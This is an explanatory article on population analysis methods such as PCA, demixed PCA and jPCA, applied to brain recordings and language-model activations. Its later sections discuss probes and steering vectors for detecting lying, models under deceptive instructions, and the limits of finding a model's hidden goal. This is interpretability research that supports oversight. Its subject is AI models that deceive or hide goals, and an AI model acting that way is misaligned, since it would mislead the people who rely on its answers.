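# Neural population analysis in neuroscience and in language models

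## Neurons, activations and what is recorded from each

Neural population analysis is a set of methods for working out what a network computes from the joint activity of many of its units. Neuroscientists developed the methods for brains, where an experimenter may record a few hundred neurons at once and has to infer the rest. Large language models provide similar data because they work by passing long lists of numbers through a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, have started to apply the same methods or arrive at similar ones. Whether a given method works for both brains and language models depends mostly on how similar the two kinds of data are, and they are less similar than the shared word "neuron" suggests.

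### A population recording

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes record the spikes of many neurons at once, and the experimenter counts how many each neuron fires in successive short time windows. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that recordings of hundreds of neurons across several brain areas are becoming common, and that researchers have shifted their attention from the responses of single cells to the dynamics of populations.

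The data have four dimensions: units, conditions, time and trials. In an invented experiment, a monkey reaches for each of eight targets 40 times while electrodes record 100 neurons for one second in 10-millisecond windows. This gives 100 × 8 × 100 × 40 counts, or 3.2 million numbers, most of them zero. A neuron with an average rate of 20 spikes per second has an expected count of only 0.2 per window. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (a common assumption, under which the variance of a count equals its mean), about 82% of that neuron's windows are empty. A single trial therefore gives little information about the underlying firing rate. Averaging over the 40 trials shrinks the error by a factor of about six, but it erases any differences between individual reaches.

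After averaging, researchers usually flatten the data into a matrix X with one row for each combination of condition and time and one column per neuron, here 800 rows by 100 columns. Each row is the population activity at one moment, a point in a space with 100 axes. The rows for one target, taken in time order, trace a trajectory through that space.

The recorded neurons are also a tiny sample. The human primary visual cortex alone has about 150 million neurons, so a recording of 500 cells in an area of that size would cover one in 300,000. Population methods cope with this by assuming that neurons are highly redundant, so that a hidden state with far fewer dimensions drives them all. Kong and colleagues write the assumption as a pair of equations, given here without an optional term for history:

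xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ, εₜ)

yₜ ~ P(g(xₜ))

Here x is the hidden state, u is external input, ε is noise in the dynamics, and y contains the recorded spike counts. The function g turns the hidden state into firing rates, and P is the distribution of the spike counts given those rates, such as a Poisson. Both the changes in the hidden state and the firing of neurons are therefore random. The experimenter observes only y and has to infer x, f and g from it.

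### Principal component analysis

The simplest way to look for a few dimensions behind many neurons is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. After subtracting each column's mean from X, PCA picks k perpendicular directions of unit length, the columns of a matrix V, so as to minimise the squared error of reconstruction:

L(V) = ‖X − XVVᵀ‖², with VᵀV = I

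XV holds the coordinates of every data point on the k directions, and XVVᵀ is the data rebuilt from those coordinates alone. The total variance is the sum of the variance kept and the variance lost, so the V that minimizes the loss also maximizes the variance kept. Suppose two neurons each have variance 4 and their covariance is 3. The first component is their sum divided by √2, with variance 7, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with variance 1. Keeping only the first component therefore reduces the data to one number per moment and retains 87.5% of their total variance.

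PCA uses no information about the task, so a component can mix the target of a reach with the time since the reach began. Demixed PCA (dPCA) addresses this by using the experimenter's labels. Variance also does not measure importance, since a direction in which activity varies little may still control the behaviour.

### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model keeps for each token on the way is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

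h(l+1) = h(l) + layer output

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a "query" from the current token's vector and a "key" from the vector of every token up to and including it, and converts the match between query and keys into weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix information from those tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. The intermediate values are the activations of what interpretability researchers call the model's neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, leaving aside the rescaling steps between blocks, the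 final vector is the sum of everything earlier components added, so a researcher can divide a prediction into their contributions.

The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again.

The closest equivalent to a population recording in a language model comes from *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025). Fernando and Guitchounts ran short passages of text through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. In each layer, they read the residual stream at the last token of the passage, before the attention step and again before the feed-forward step. Each passage therefore gave 64 readings of 4,096 numbers. For PCA, they stacked the readings from all passages and layers into one matrix (1,000 passages would make 64,000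 rows), subtracted the mean and kept two components. They found that activations grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so the first components of a PCA that pools the layers will probably reflect much of that growth.

Fernando and Guitchounts call the 4,096 entries "units" rather than neurons. The distinction matters because the residual stream has no privileged axes. One could in principle rotate them all, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. PCA finds the same trajectory before and after such a rotation, but a finding about a single unit, such as unit 1,207, might no longer hold. They found it striking that single units nonetheless stay strongly correlated from one layer to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Some of this follows from the architecture, because when a layer adds a small vector to a large one, the result resembles the large one, whichever axes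 are used.

### Where brain data and model data differ

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described most of the differences in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). The figure for the visual cortex above also comes from that essay.

| | Brain recording | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Hundreds of neurons out of millions | Every activation |
| Measurement noise | Large; spike counts vary from trial to trial | None |
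| Connections | Mostly unknown, and their strengths more so | Every weight known |
| Repetition | Limited trials; cells change and electrodes come out | Any input, any number of times, on the same network |
| Intervention | Silencing or driving some neurons, for example with light | Setting any unit to any value, or editing weights |
| Time | Physical time | Layers or generated tokens |

Much of the analysis in neuroscience serves to recover smooth firing rates from sparse spikes, which is unnecessary for a language model. The methods for summarising how thousands of numbers vary together may still be useful. A neuroscientist has to estimate the rule f, but a transformer's weights are known, so a researcher can run f as code and differentiate it.

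"Trial" is the word that translates worst. The same prompt through the same weights gives the same activations, so there is nothing to average away. A researcher who wants variation within a condition has to take it from different prompts of the same type, or from different continuations of one prompt, and this is variation in content. Treating it as noise throws away real differences in what the model was processing. (Strictly, repeated runs are not always identical. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, cite work in which rounding errors and the batching of requests on graphics chips led to divergent outputs. But that is a defect of the hardware setup, which an experimenter can largely control.)

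An investigator can read every activation in a language model but can test it on only a small fraction of the texts it might be given, so the sampling problem remains for inputs, though not for units.

### Layers as time, tokens as time

A brain recording is already ordered in time, but a researcher studying a transformer has to choose what to treat as time, and each choice defines a different system. Jaca and colleagues call a path across the layers "vertical" and a path across the generated tokens "horizontal". In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) writes the two as separate maps and adds a third for the steps of training.

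When layers are treated as time, the text stays fixed and the state is the set of all the tokens' vectors at layer l. The update h(l+1) = h(l) + layer output resembles one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, which gives the dynamical reading much of its appeal. The update is deterministic, but every layer has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at each step, whereas the models that neuroscientists fit to recordings often keep one rule throughout. A resting point of layer 10 need not be a resting point of layer 11. The run is also short, between 6 and about 100 layers by Farid's count, so ideas about long-run behaviour, such as an attractor towards which activity settles, need versions for a finite number of steps. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) keeps the picture of motion through depth but argues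 that the motion is not enough to determine the computation.

If each token counts as one time step, the weights are the same at every step and the state is the whole text so far. The text grows by one token per step, so the system never returns to an earlier state, and any claim about a loop concerns only the most recent tokens. The model samples each new token at random, and the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is its score and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the token with the highest score.

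A language model's computation is deterministic up to the token draw, which affects later activations only through the token it adds to the text. Two runs from the same prompt therefore have the same activations until the first token on which they differ. In the equations for brain data, ε corresponds to the token draw, and y has no noise. Neural noise, which disturbs every cell at every moment, has no close counterpart in a language model. Jaca and colleagues describe generation as a deterministic map from one window of hidden states to the next, which fits greedy decoding. Sampling requires Farid's description of generation as a chain of random choices.

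Most studies of how activations change from token to token record much less than the model's full state. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a typical example, the model greedily generates up to 512 tokens. The experimenters then run the prompt and answer through the model again and store the final layer's vector for the last prompt token and each generated token. The resulting matrix has the same layout as a neuroscientist's, with time down the rows and units across the columns. However, one row does not determine the next, because attention also draws on all the earlier tokens. A rule of motion fitted from row to row is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested in each case.

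Splicing prompt and answer into one trajectory is also risky, because the model computes its states over the prompt in a context that someone else supplied, and its states over the answer in a context that increasingly consists of its own output. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging over generated tokens revealed a structure that did not appear for prompt tokens. An analysis can also keep both tokens and layers as axes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how the states change along each axis separately, to compare correct with incorrect answers.

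### What interpretability already uses, and the case for borrowing

Interpretability researchers often use probes. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a variable from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but the model may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers train SAEs in the hope that each feature will respond to only one.

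Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in which it had greatly increased the activity representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

One argument for borrowing more from neuroscience is that neuroscientists had already faced the same obstacles, with too many dimensions to inspect and no obvious unit of analysis. Computational neuroscientists had long studied codes spread over many neurons, sparse coding and the geometry of representations, and some researchers who know both fields think interpretability researchers lost time by working these out again. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, likewise observes that machine learning researchers often reinvent similar tools when they do not borrow them.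 Fernando and Guitchounts compare the search for small circuits with the old idea of a "grandmother cell", one neuron per concept, and recommend studying the dynamics of whole populations instead, as neuroscientists went on to do.

At the Cosyne conference in 2026, Olah asked neuroscientists to help study language models. He argued that models are easier to study than brains, so if nobody can understand models, probably nobody can understand the brain either. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee accepts this argument but reports that the audience was unenthusiastic, because many wanted to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

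A harder objection to borrowing from neuroscience is that its recordings have become larger and finer over the past decade, yet a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" (Ba, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability*). According to the essay in The Transmitter, even perfect access may not be enough. In the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and 20 neurons already have about a million subsets. The essay also cites a result showing that dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes PCA, can produce a low-dimensional summary that matches a model's behaviour on the training data but fails on new kinds of data.

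## Separating task variables in population activity

Many neurons in higher brain areas respond to several features of a task at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. PCA leaves these features mixed, whereas demixed PCA (dPCA) finds separate components for each labelled variable. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the current form of dPCA and tried it on recordings from four experiments, including one that tested memory for touch.

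In the touch task, a device vibrated against a monkey's fingertip, paused for three seconds and vibrated again. The monkey then pressed one of two buttons to report which vibration had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies between 10 and 34 Hz, which combined with the two possible decisions gives 12 conditions. The data cover 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkey had to remember the first frequency during the pause. The experimenter wants to find that memory in the population activity and separate it from the decision and from changes that occur in every trial.

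Targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR), which Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013, does this with a linear regression for each neuron:

rate = β₀ + β₁ × stimulus + β₂ × decision

The β₁ values of all the neurons form a vector, and projecting the activity onto it gives a stimulus component. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes how Mante's group applied this method to recordings from monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots. Motion and colour evidence lay along distinct axes in prefrontal activity, and the evidence that the monkey had to ignore was still present in that activity.

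Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead finds the axis on which the classes are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. It separates classes well but can distort the distances between them. If two stimuli evoke similar activity and a third evokes very different activity, LDA may space all three evenly.

### How dPCA works

Let X be the matrix of firing rates, now with one row per neuron and one column per moment (the transpose of the layout used for PCA above), and with the mean of each row subtracted. dPCA first splits X into a sum of averages:

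X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise

X_time is the average over all trials at each moment. X_stimulus is the average over trials with the same stimulus, minus X_time, and X_decision is calculated the same way for trials with the same decision. X_interaction is each condition's average minus those three terms, and X_noise is each trial's deviation from its condition's average. If every condition has the same number of trials, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance, as in an analysis of variance.

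For each term except the noise, dPCA then finds a decoder matrix D and an encoder matrix F. Together they minimise

L = Σ ‖X_term − F D X‖²

The decoder reduces the full activity to a few numbers, and the encoder turns those numbers back into activity. PCA uses the same axes for both jobs. Because the terms are uncorrelated, each part of the loss splits in two:

‖X_term − F D X_term‖² + ‖F D (X − X_term)‖²

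The first part is the variance of the chosen variable that the components miss, and the second is all the other variance that they capture. The output of a good stimulus decoder therefore varies with the stimulus and does not change when anything else does.

The minimum has an exact solution, known as reduced-rank regression:

1. Compute A = X_term Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, the matrix that best predicts X_term from X by least squares.
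2. Run PCA on the predictions AX and keep the leading directions as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Set F = U and D = UᵀA.

With many neurons and few trials, A will partly fit noise. Kobak and colleagues therefore added a penalty μ‖FD‖² to the loss, which changes XXᵀ to XXᵀ + μI in the first step. To choose μ, they held out one trial per neuron in each condition, fitted dPCA to the averages of the rest, and measured how well the held-out trials predicted those averages. They repeated this for ten random splits and chose the μ with the lowest mean error. The penalty made little difference in their data, presumably because the regression already included an estimate of each neuron's noise. It would matter much more for a residual stream of 4,096 entries and a few hundred prompts, where XXᵀ has no inverse.

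### What dPCA found in brains

| Method | Uses labels | Components | Variance captured in the touch data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the neurons tuned to each variable | Yes | 2 | 23% |
| TDR | Yes | 2 | 22% |
| LDA | Yes | – | Not designed to reconstruct activity |
| PCA | No | 6 | 69% |
| dPCA | Yes | Any number | Almost as much as PCA with the same number |

The comparison is a little unfair to TDR, which had two components while PCA had six. TDR as Mante's group used it also leaves out activity that is the same in every condition, which made up 65–90% of the non-noise variance across the four experiments.

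dPCA's advantage over PCA is in the separation. Kobak and colleagues computed, for each component, the share of its variance that belongs to its largest term. Averaged over the first 15 components, the share was 0.98 for dPCA and 0.76 for PCA, and for single neurons it was 0.55. One stimulus component lasted through the whole pause, as a memory of the first frequency should. A second showed that the axis carrying the frequency turned during the pause.

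The number of components can exceed the number of separate signals. The second and third decision components looked like time derivatives of the first. Kobak and colleagues say this is probably an artefact of pooling neurons from different sessions. If neuron i carries a signal z(t) with weight aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its activity is roughly aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t), so a single signal whose timing varies across neurons produces an extra component shaped like its derivative.

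PCA forces its axes to be perpendicular, but dPCA does not require this of axes for different variables. Bayones and colleagues point out that near-perpendicular axes from dPCA are therefore a finding about the brain. In the four experiments, most pairs of encoder axes for different variables were close to perpendicular, but 38 of 277 clearly were not.

In a recent example from the rat hippocampus, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*) recorded 1,861 neurons while nine rats ran along the same track towards goals that changed between blocks of trials. Two position components captured 40.1% of the variance and the block component only 4.9%, but the goal could be decoded from activity along the block axis, and decoding along the position axes was close to chance. PCA orders components by variance, so it would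 probably have ranked the block component low.

### An example with four conditions

Suppose a model reads true or false statements under an instruction to answer either truthfully or falsely. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has two units and there is no time axis. The second column below gives invented mean activations for the four combinations of truth value and instruction, and the other columns give three ways of reading them.

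| Statement, instruction | Mean activation | Along (1, 1) | Along (2, 1) | With (2, −1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, truthful | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| True, false | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False, truthful | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| False, false | (−3, −3) | −6 | −9 | −1 |

The covariance matrix of the four points has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. The first principal component is therefore (1, 1), which explains 90% of the variance. This component mixes the two variables, so a true statement with an instruction to answer falsely and a false statement with an instruction to answer truthfully both project to 0 on it.

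The dPCA split starts with averages. The average over the two true cells is (2, 1) and over the two false cells (−2, −1), so X_truth is ±(2, 1). In the same way, X_instruction is ±(1, 2). These two terms add up to all four points exactly, so the interaction is zero. The truth encoder is (2, 1), the direction in which activity moves when a statement changes from false to true. The truth decoder must give 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (1, 2), so it must be (2, −1)/3. Its output depends only on whether the statement is true. The formula above gives the same encoder and decoder up to scale, since only the product FD is fixed.

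A common shortcut is to read along the difference of means, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Here it is (4, 2), or (2, 1) after rescaling. Reading along (2, 1) gives 9, 1, −1 and −9 in the four cells, so the result also depends on the instruction. All four signs are right, but the two middle values are close to zero. If each unit also has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, this reading has the wrong sign in about a third of cases in the middle two cells, compared with 9% when reading along (2, −1)/3.

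Noise also changes the best decoder. With that same noise, dPCA's truth decoder turns from (2, −1) to (4, −1). It now picks up some of the instruction but less noise, and its overall error falls from 9% to about 6%. As the noise grows, the decoder approaches (2, 1), the difference of means. Some leakage from other variables is therefore normal in a decoder fitted to noisy data.

In this example, the encoders are TDR's regression coefficients, (2, 1) for truth and (1, 2) for the instruction. TDR then makes its axes perpendicular, one after another. If truth comes first, its axis stays at (2, 1) and remains contaminated, while the instruction's axis moves to (−1, 2) and is clean. In the reverse order, the truth axis is clean instead. Kobak and colleagues ran into this problem in real data and had to choose the best order separately for each experiment.

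LDA finds the same truth decoder as dPCA here, with or without the noise. For a variable with only two values, dPCA's decoder has no advantage over a good linear classifier, but dPCA also provides an encoder and describes all the variables jointly.

### Reading and steering

Suppose a researcher wants to steer the model to treat a false statement as true while the instruction to answer truthfully stays the same. The activation should move from (−1, 1) to (3, 3), which the researcher can achieve by adding twice the encoder, (4, 2). If the researcher instead moves along the decoder direction until the truth reading rises from −1 to 1, a step of (2.4, −1.2), the activation ends at (1.4, −0.2). That point is far from (3, 3) and close to (1, −1), the cell for a true statement with an instruction to answer falsely. Moving along the best direction for reading truth has also changed the instruction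 reading, along (−1, 2)/3, from 1 to −0.6.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the underlying problem for brain imaging. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor contains none of the signal. In another example, the optimal classifier gives a sensor with no information about the classes twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon relying on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

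Their remedy converts a decoder w into the matching encoder, which they call an activation pattern:

a = Σw / Var(wᵀx)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the data x. For the truth decoder (2, −1)/3, the formula gives the correct direction, (2, 1). But it does not correct for a bad decoder. For the contaminated decoder (2, 1), it gives a multiple of (14, 13), which is almost parallel to the mixed direction (1, 1). The formula shows how activity varies with whatever the decoder reads, which may not be the labelled variable.

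Haufe and colleagues addressed interpretation, not steering, and an encoder may not steer well either. The encoder describes how activity differs between prompts, but the effect of an added vector depends on what later layers read. If a later layer reads truth only along (2, −1), the step along the decoder is more efficient, with a length of 2.7 against 4.5. The argument for the encoder is that it moves the activation to where the model's activations normally lie, and so leaves the other variables unchanged.

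### Probes, mean differences and steering vectors

Interpretability researchers use the same objects under other names. The weights of a linear probe are a decoder, and a difference of means is an encoder if the other variables are balanced. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that a regression from task labels to hidden states returns exactly the mean hidden state of each task, so TDR's regression and the difference-of-means method are equivalent for such labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses the neuroscientists' terms to distinguish a decoding probe, which predicts a property from the activations, from an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the property.

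PCA can fail to separate task variables in language models for the same reason it can in brains. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a linear probe that could detect how recently a model had learned something during training. Activations for earlier and later material overlapped completely on the first two principal components, and the first ten together explained less than 30% of the variance.

Probe weights can differ greatly from encoders in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. Across 150 probes on two models, the median cosine similarity between Haufe's pattern and the difference of means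 was 0.99. Between the pattern and the probe's own weights, it was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The 0.99 is less surprising than it looks, because the pattern and the difference of means are algebraically the same vector for a least-squares classifier. The low similarity between the pattern and the weights means that a researcher who steers with the weights is mostly pushing in a direction other than the pattern.

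Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from means. For each question, they took the mean of the states that worked, subtracted half the mean of the states that failed, and rotated one hidden state towards the result before the model answered. Accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning step by step. This shows that such directions exist, but not how to find one for a new question, because identifying the states that worked requires knowing the right answer, and averaging the directions over a task removed the gain.

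*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) likewise warns that a probe may find a real direction for correctness that is still not the best one for steering. A vector can also steer well without being decodable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its activations. Some steered with over 90% accuracy even though translating them into vocabulary scores gave incoherent words. "Decodable" here refers only to this translation, and a trained probe might still have read the task from the same activations.

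*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) offers a fair way to compare directions. It scales each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe output as the average true statement. It then adds the scaled vector to the model's activations and measures how far the model's answer shifts from "false" to "true". In the four-cell example, this scaling gives steps of (2.4, −1.2) for the decoder and (4, 2) for the encoder. Both steps change the probe's output by the same amount, so the two directions can be compared only by their effects on the model's behaviour.

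Which cells a researcher compares matters as much as the method. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes earlier probes, some trained by contrasting true with false statements and others by presenting the same true facts with an instruction to be honest or to be untruthful. In the four-cell example, the second contrast is (3, 3) minus (1, −1), or (2, 4), which is the encoder of the instruction, not of truth. Comparing only truthful answers about true statements with false answers about false ones would give (6, 6), a mixture of both. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to separate such mixtures afterwards by splitting a steering vector into several basis vectors and having a language model describe what each one does to the output. Balanced conditions would prevent some of the mixing.

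### Missing and unbalanced conditions

dPCA needs data from every combination of the labelled variables. Animals do not always provide them. In one of the experiments that Kobak and colleagues reanalysed, rats made practically no errors on pure odours, so the error conditions were missing and the pure odours had to be dropped from the fit. Unequal numbers are a milder form of the same problem. If the four-cell data had 100 examples in each of the first and last cells but 10 in each of the middle two, the average true statement would move from (2, 1) to (2.8, 2.6), close to the mixed direction. Weighting every cell equally, as dPCA does in its version for unbalanced data, corrects this. An empty cell has no such remedy without further assumptions, such as a linear model that fills in the gap.

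Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can mislead when its training data leaves out some combinations of task variables. A model learned a game in which it had to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned to decode either one. Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they ranked a case with bit 1 above a case with bit 0, where 0.5 is chance. On trials with a rival, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so they may have decoded a retained copy of it. Still, the low score was not evidence that the model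 had lost the true bit.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has the same ambiguity. It describes nearly the same experiment as the four-cell example, run on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, and the probes predicted the instructed answer well under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They infer that the factual signal survives a deceptive instruction. But under a deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. High accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two the model represents.

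The model's correct answer is "true" when the statement is true and the instruction is to answer truthfully, or when the statement is false and the instruction is to answer falsely. In dPCA's terms, the answer is the interaction of the two variables. The interaction is zero in the four-cell example, so no linear decoder could recover the answer from those mean activations, although one can recover both of the variables that determine it. The interaction also depends on which variables the researcher labels. If the researcher labelled truth and answer instead, the instruction would be the interaction. Kobak and colleagues found a case of this in a task where monkeys compared the positions of two squares. Strong interaction components encoded the position of the second square, which follows from the position of the first and whether the two matched.

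### dPCA on language models

The only known application of dPCA to vectors from a language model is in a study of human narratives, *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025). Nour, McNamee and colleagues had 1,100 participants tell the story of Cinderella or describe a daily routine. They split the accounts into short utterances and used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each into a vector of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They then used dPCA to extract a subspace for the passage of time that the two kinds of account shared. The study did not examine how the model computes the embeddings, and no published study appears to have applied dPCA to a model's internal activations to study the model's computations.

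The closest relative in language model research may be the regression that Long and colleagues took from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. It models the activation for a statement as

x = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P captures how the effect of truth changes with negation, which is an interaction term. Adding the instruction as another labelled variable would bring the model close to a full dPCA split.

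Such a study would be easier to run on a language model than on a monkey, because a researcher can write the same number of prompts for every combination of variables. The researcher can't balance the model's own choices this way. If one variable is whether the model lies of its own accord, some combinations may have almost no examples, as happened with the rats that made no errors.

The number of interaction terms also grows exponentially with the number of labelled variables. Kobak and colleagues found that separating three variables (time, stimulus and decision) satisfactorily already required about 100 neurons. A language model has plenty of units, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations of values that need prompts. Separation can also fail regardless of the amount of data. If truth and the instruction both moved activity along (2, 1), no linear decoder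 could tell them apart. For continuous variables, Bayones and colleagues point to model-based versions of TDR, which estimate the activity patterns as functions of the variables and can work on single trials.

dPCA has no component for a variable that nobody labelled. If such a variable is unrelated to the labels, its effect ends up in the noise term. If it is correlated with a label, its effect goes to that label's component. When the false statements in a dataset are longer than the true ones, a "truth" component will partly measure length, and nothing in the output of dPCA will reveal it. An investigator looking for a hidden goal does not know what to label, which limits the method to testing specific suspicions. Sparse component analysis, a newer method that Bayones and colleagues describe, needs no labels and looks for components that are each active for only part of the time, but someone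 then has to work out what the components mean.

dPCA also works only with averages and straight axes. Suppose that true statements push a unit up in half of all contexts and down in the other half, while false statements leave it alone. The averages for true and false are then equal and X_truth is zero, even though the size of the unit's activity gives the answer away. Labelling the context would recover the effect as an interaction, if the researcher knew which contexts to label. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) takes an unlabelled approach to codes of this kind. It divides the space of activations into regions and fits a separate small set of directions within each.

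## Finding rotations in population activity

dPCA ignores the order of events. It would find the same axes if an experimenter scrambled the time points in the same way for every trial. jPCA depends on that order, because it finds the planes in which population activity turns most consistently. Its inventors built it for an argument about the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement.

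On the older view, each neuron's firing rate represents features of the movement:

rate of neuron n = fₙ(hand velocity, target position, …)

On the dynamical view, the population largely drives itself:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the population activity and u is external input. A neuron's activity may still correlate with hand velocity, but only incidentally. If the second view is right, population activity should change over time according to roughly the same rule whichever way the arm moves.

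### How jPCA works

1. Average each neuron's rate over the trials of each condition, and scale the neurons to similar ranges.
2. At every time point, subtract the average over all conditions. What remains is how the conditions differ.
3. Run PCA and keep the first six components, so that each moment in each condition becomes a vector x of six numbers.
4. Estimate dx/dt from the differences between successive moments.
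5. Find the matrix M that best fits dx/dt = Mx by least squares, allowing only skew-symmetric matrices, for which Mᵀ = −M.
6. Plot x in the plane given by the pair of eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

If M is skew-symmetric, Mx is always at right angles to x, so activity stays at a fixed distance from the origin and can only rotate around it. The eigenvalues come in pairs ±iω, where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. Researchers also fit dx/dt = Mx with no restriction on M, and divide the R² of the skew-symmetric fit by the R² of the unrestricted fit. A ratio of 1 means rotation accounts for everything a linear rule can predict.

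Two units are enough to show what jPCA responds to. Let the first be x₁ = cos ωt and the second x₂ = sin ωt. Then

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

This is a skew-symmetric rule with a perfect fit, and the point (x₁, x₂) travels round a circle. Two unconnected units could produce this pattern if they received the same input, the second a quarter of a cycle later, even though the equations can be read as each unit driving the other. A smaller lag would give an ellipse, and no lag would give a straight line. jPCA therefore detects a consistent lag, but explaining the lag requires other evidence.

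### Rotations during reaching

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, applied jPCA to recordings from four monkeys that reached for targets on a screen. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curving around barriers. The recordings included 469 neurons from single electrodes and 364 units from implanted arrays. The analysis used 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before the rapid change in activity that precedes a movement.

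Activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even reaches in opposite directions. The best plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes together accounted for 50–70%. The skew-symmetric fit was nearly as good as the unconstrained one. The population's state while the monkey waited to move predicted where on the circle the rotation would begin, although the preparatory tuning of single neurons barely predicted their tuning during the movement.

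Churchland and colleagues then tested whether the older view could also explain the rotations. The activity of simulated neurons did not rotate consistently, whether they were tuned to hand velocity or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed only weak rotation. Yet a sum of two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across the data sets. Faster reaches came with larger rotations but not faster ones, which is hard to explain if neurons just track the speed of the hand. They concluded that the motor cortex is best understood as a dynamical system that generates movement.

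### Neurons that fire in sequence

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of these data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their average response peaked, and found a wave of activity running through the population. Sorting by peak time produces a wave from any data, even noise, so the wave is meaningful only if the order also holds in individual conditions. They found that the order did hold there, with some jitter.

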